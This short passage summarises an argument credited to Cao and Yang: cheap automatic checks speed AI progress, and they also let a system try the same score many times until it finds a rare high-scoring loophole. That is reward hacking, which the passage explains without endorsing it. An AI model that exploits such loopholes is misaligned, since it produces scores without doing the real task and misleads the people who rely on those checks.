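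Cao and Yang attribute AI's fastest progress to automatic checks that are easy to run. These checks also let a system make a very large number of attempts at the same score, which is when it is most likely to find a rare, high-scoring loophole.
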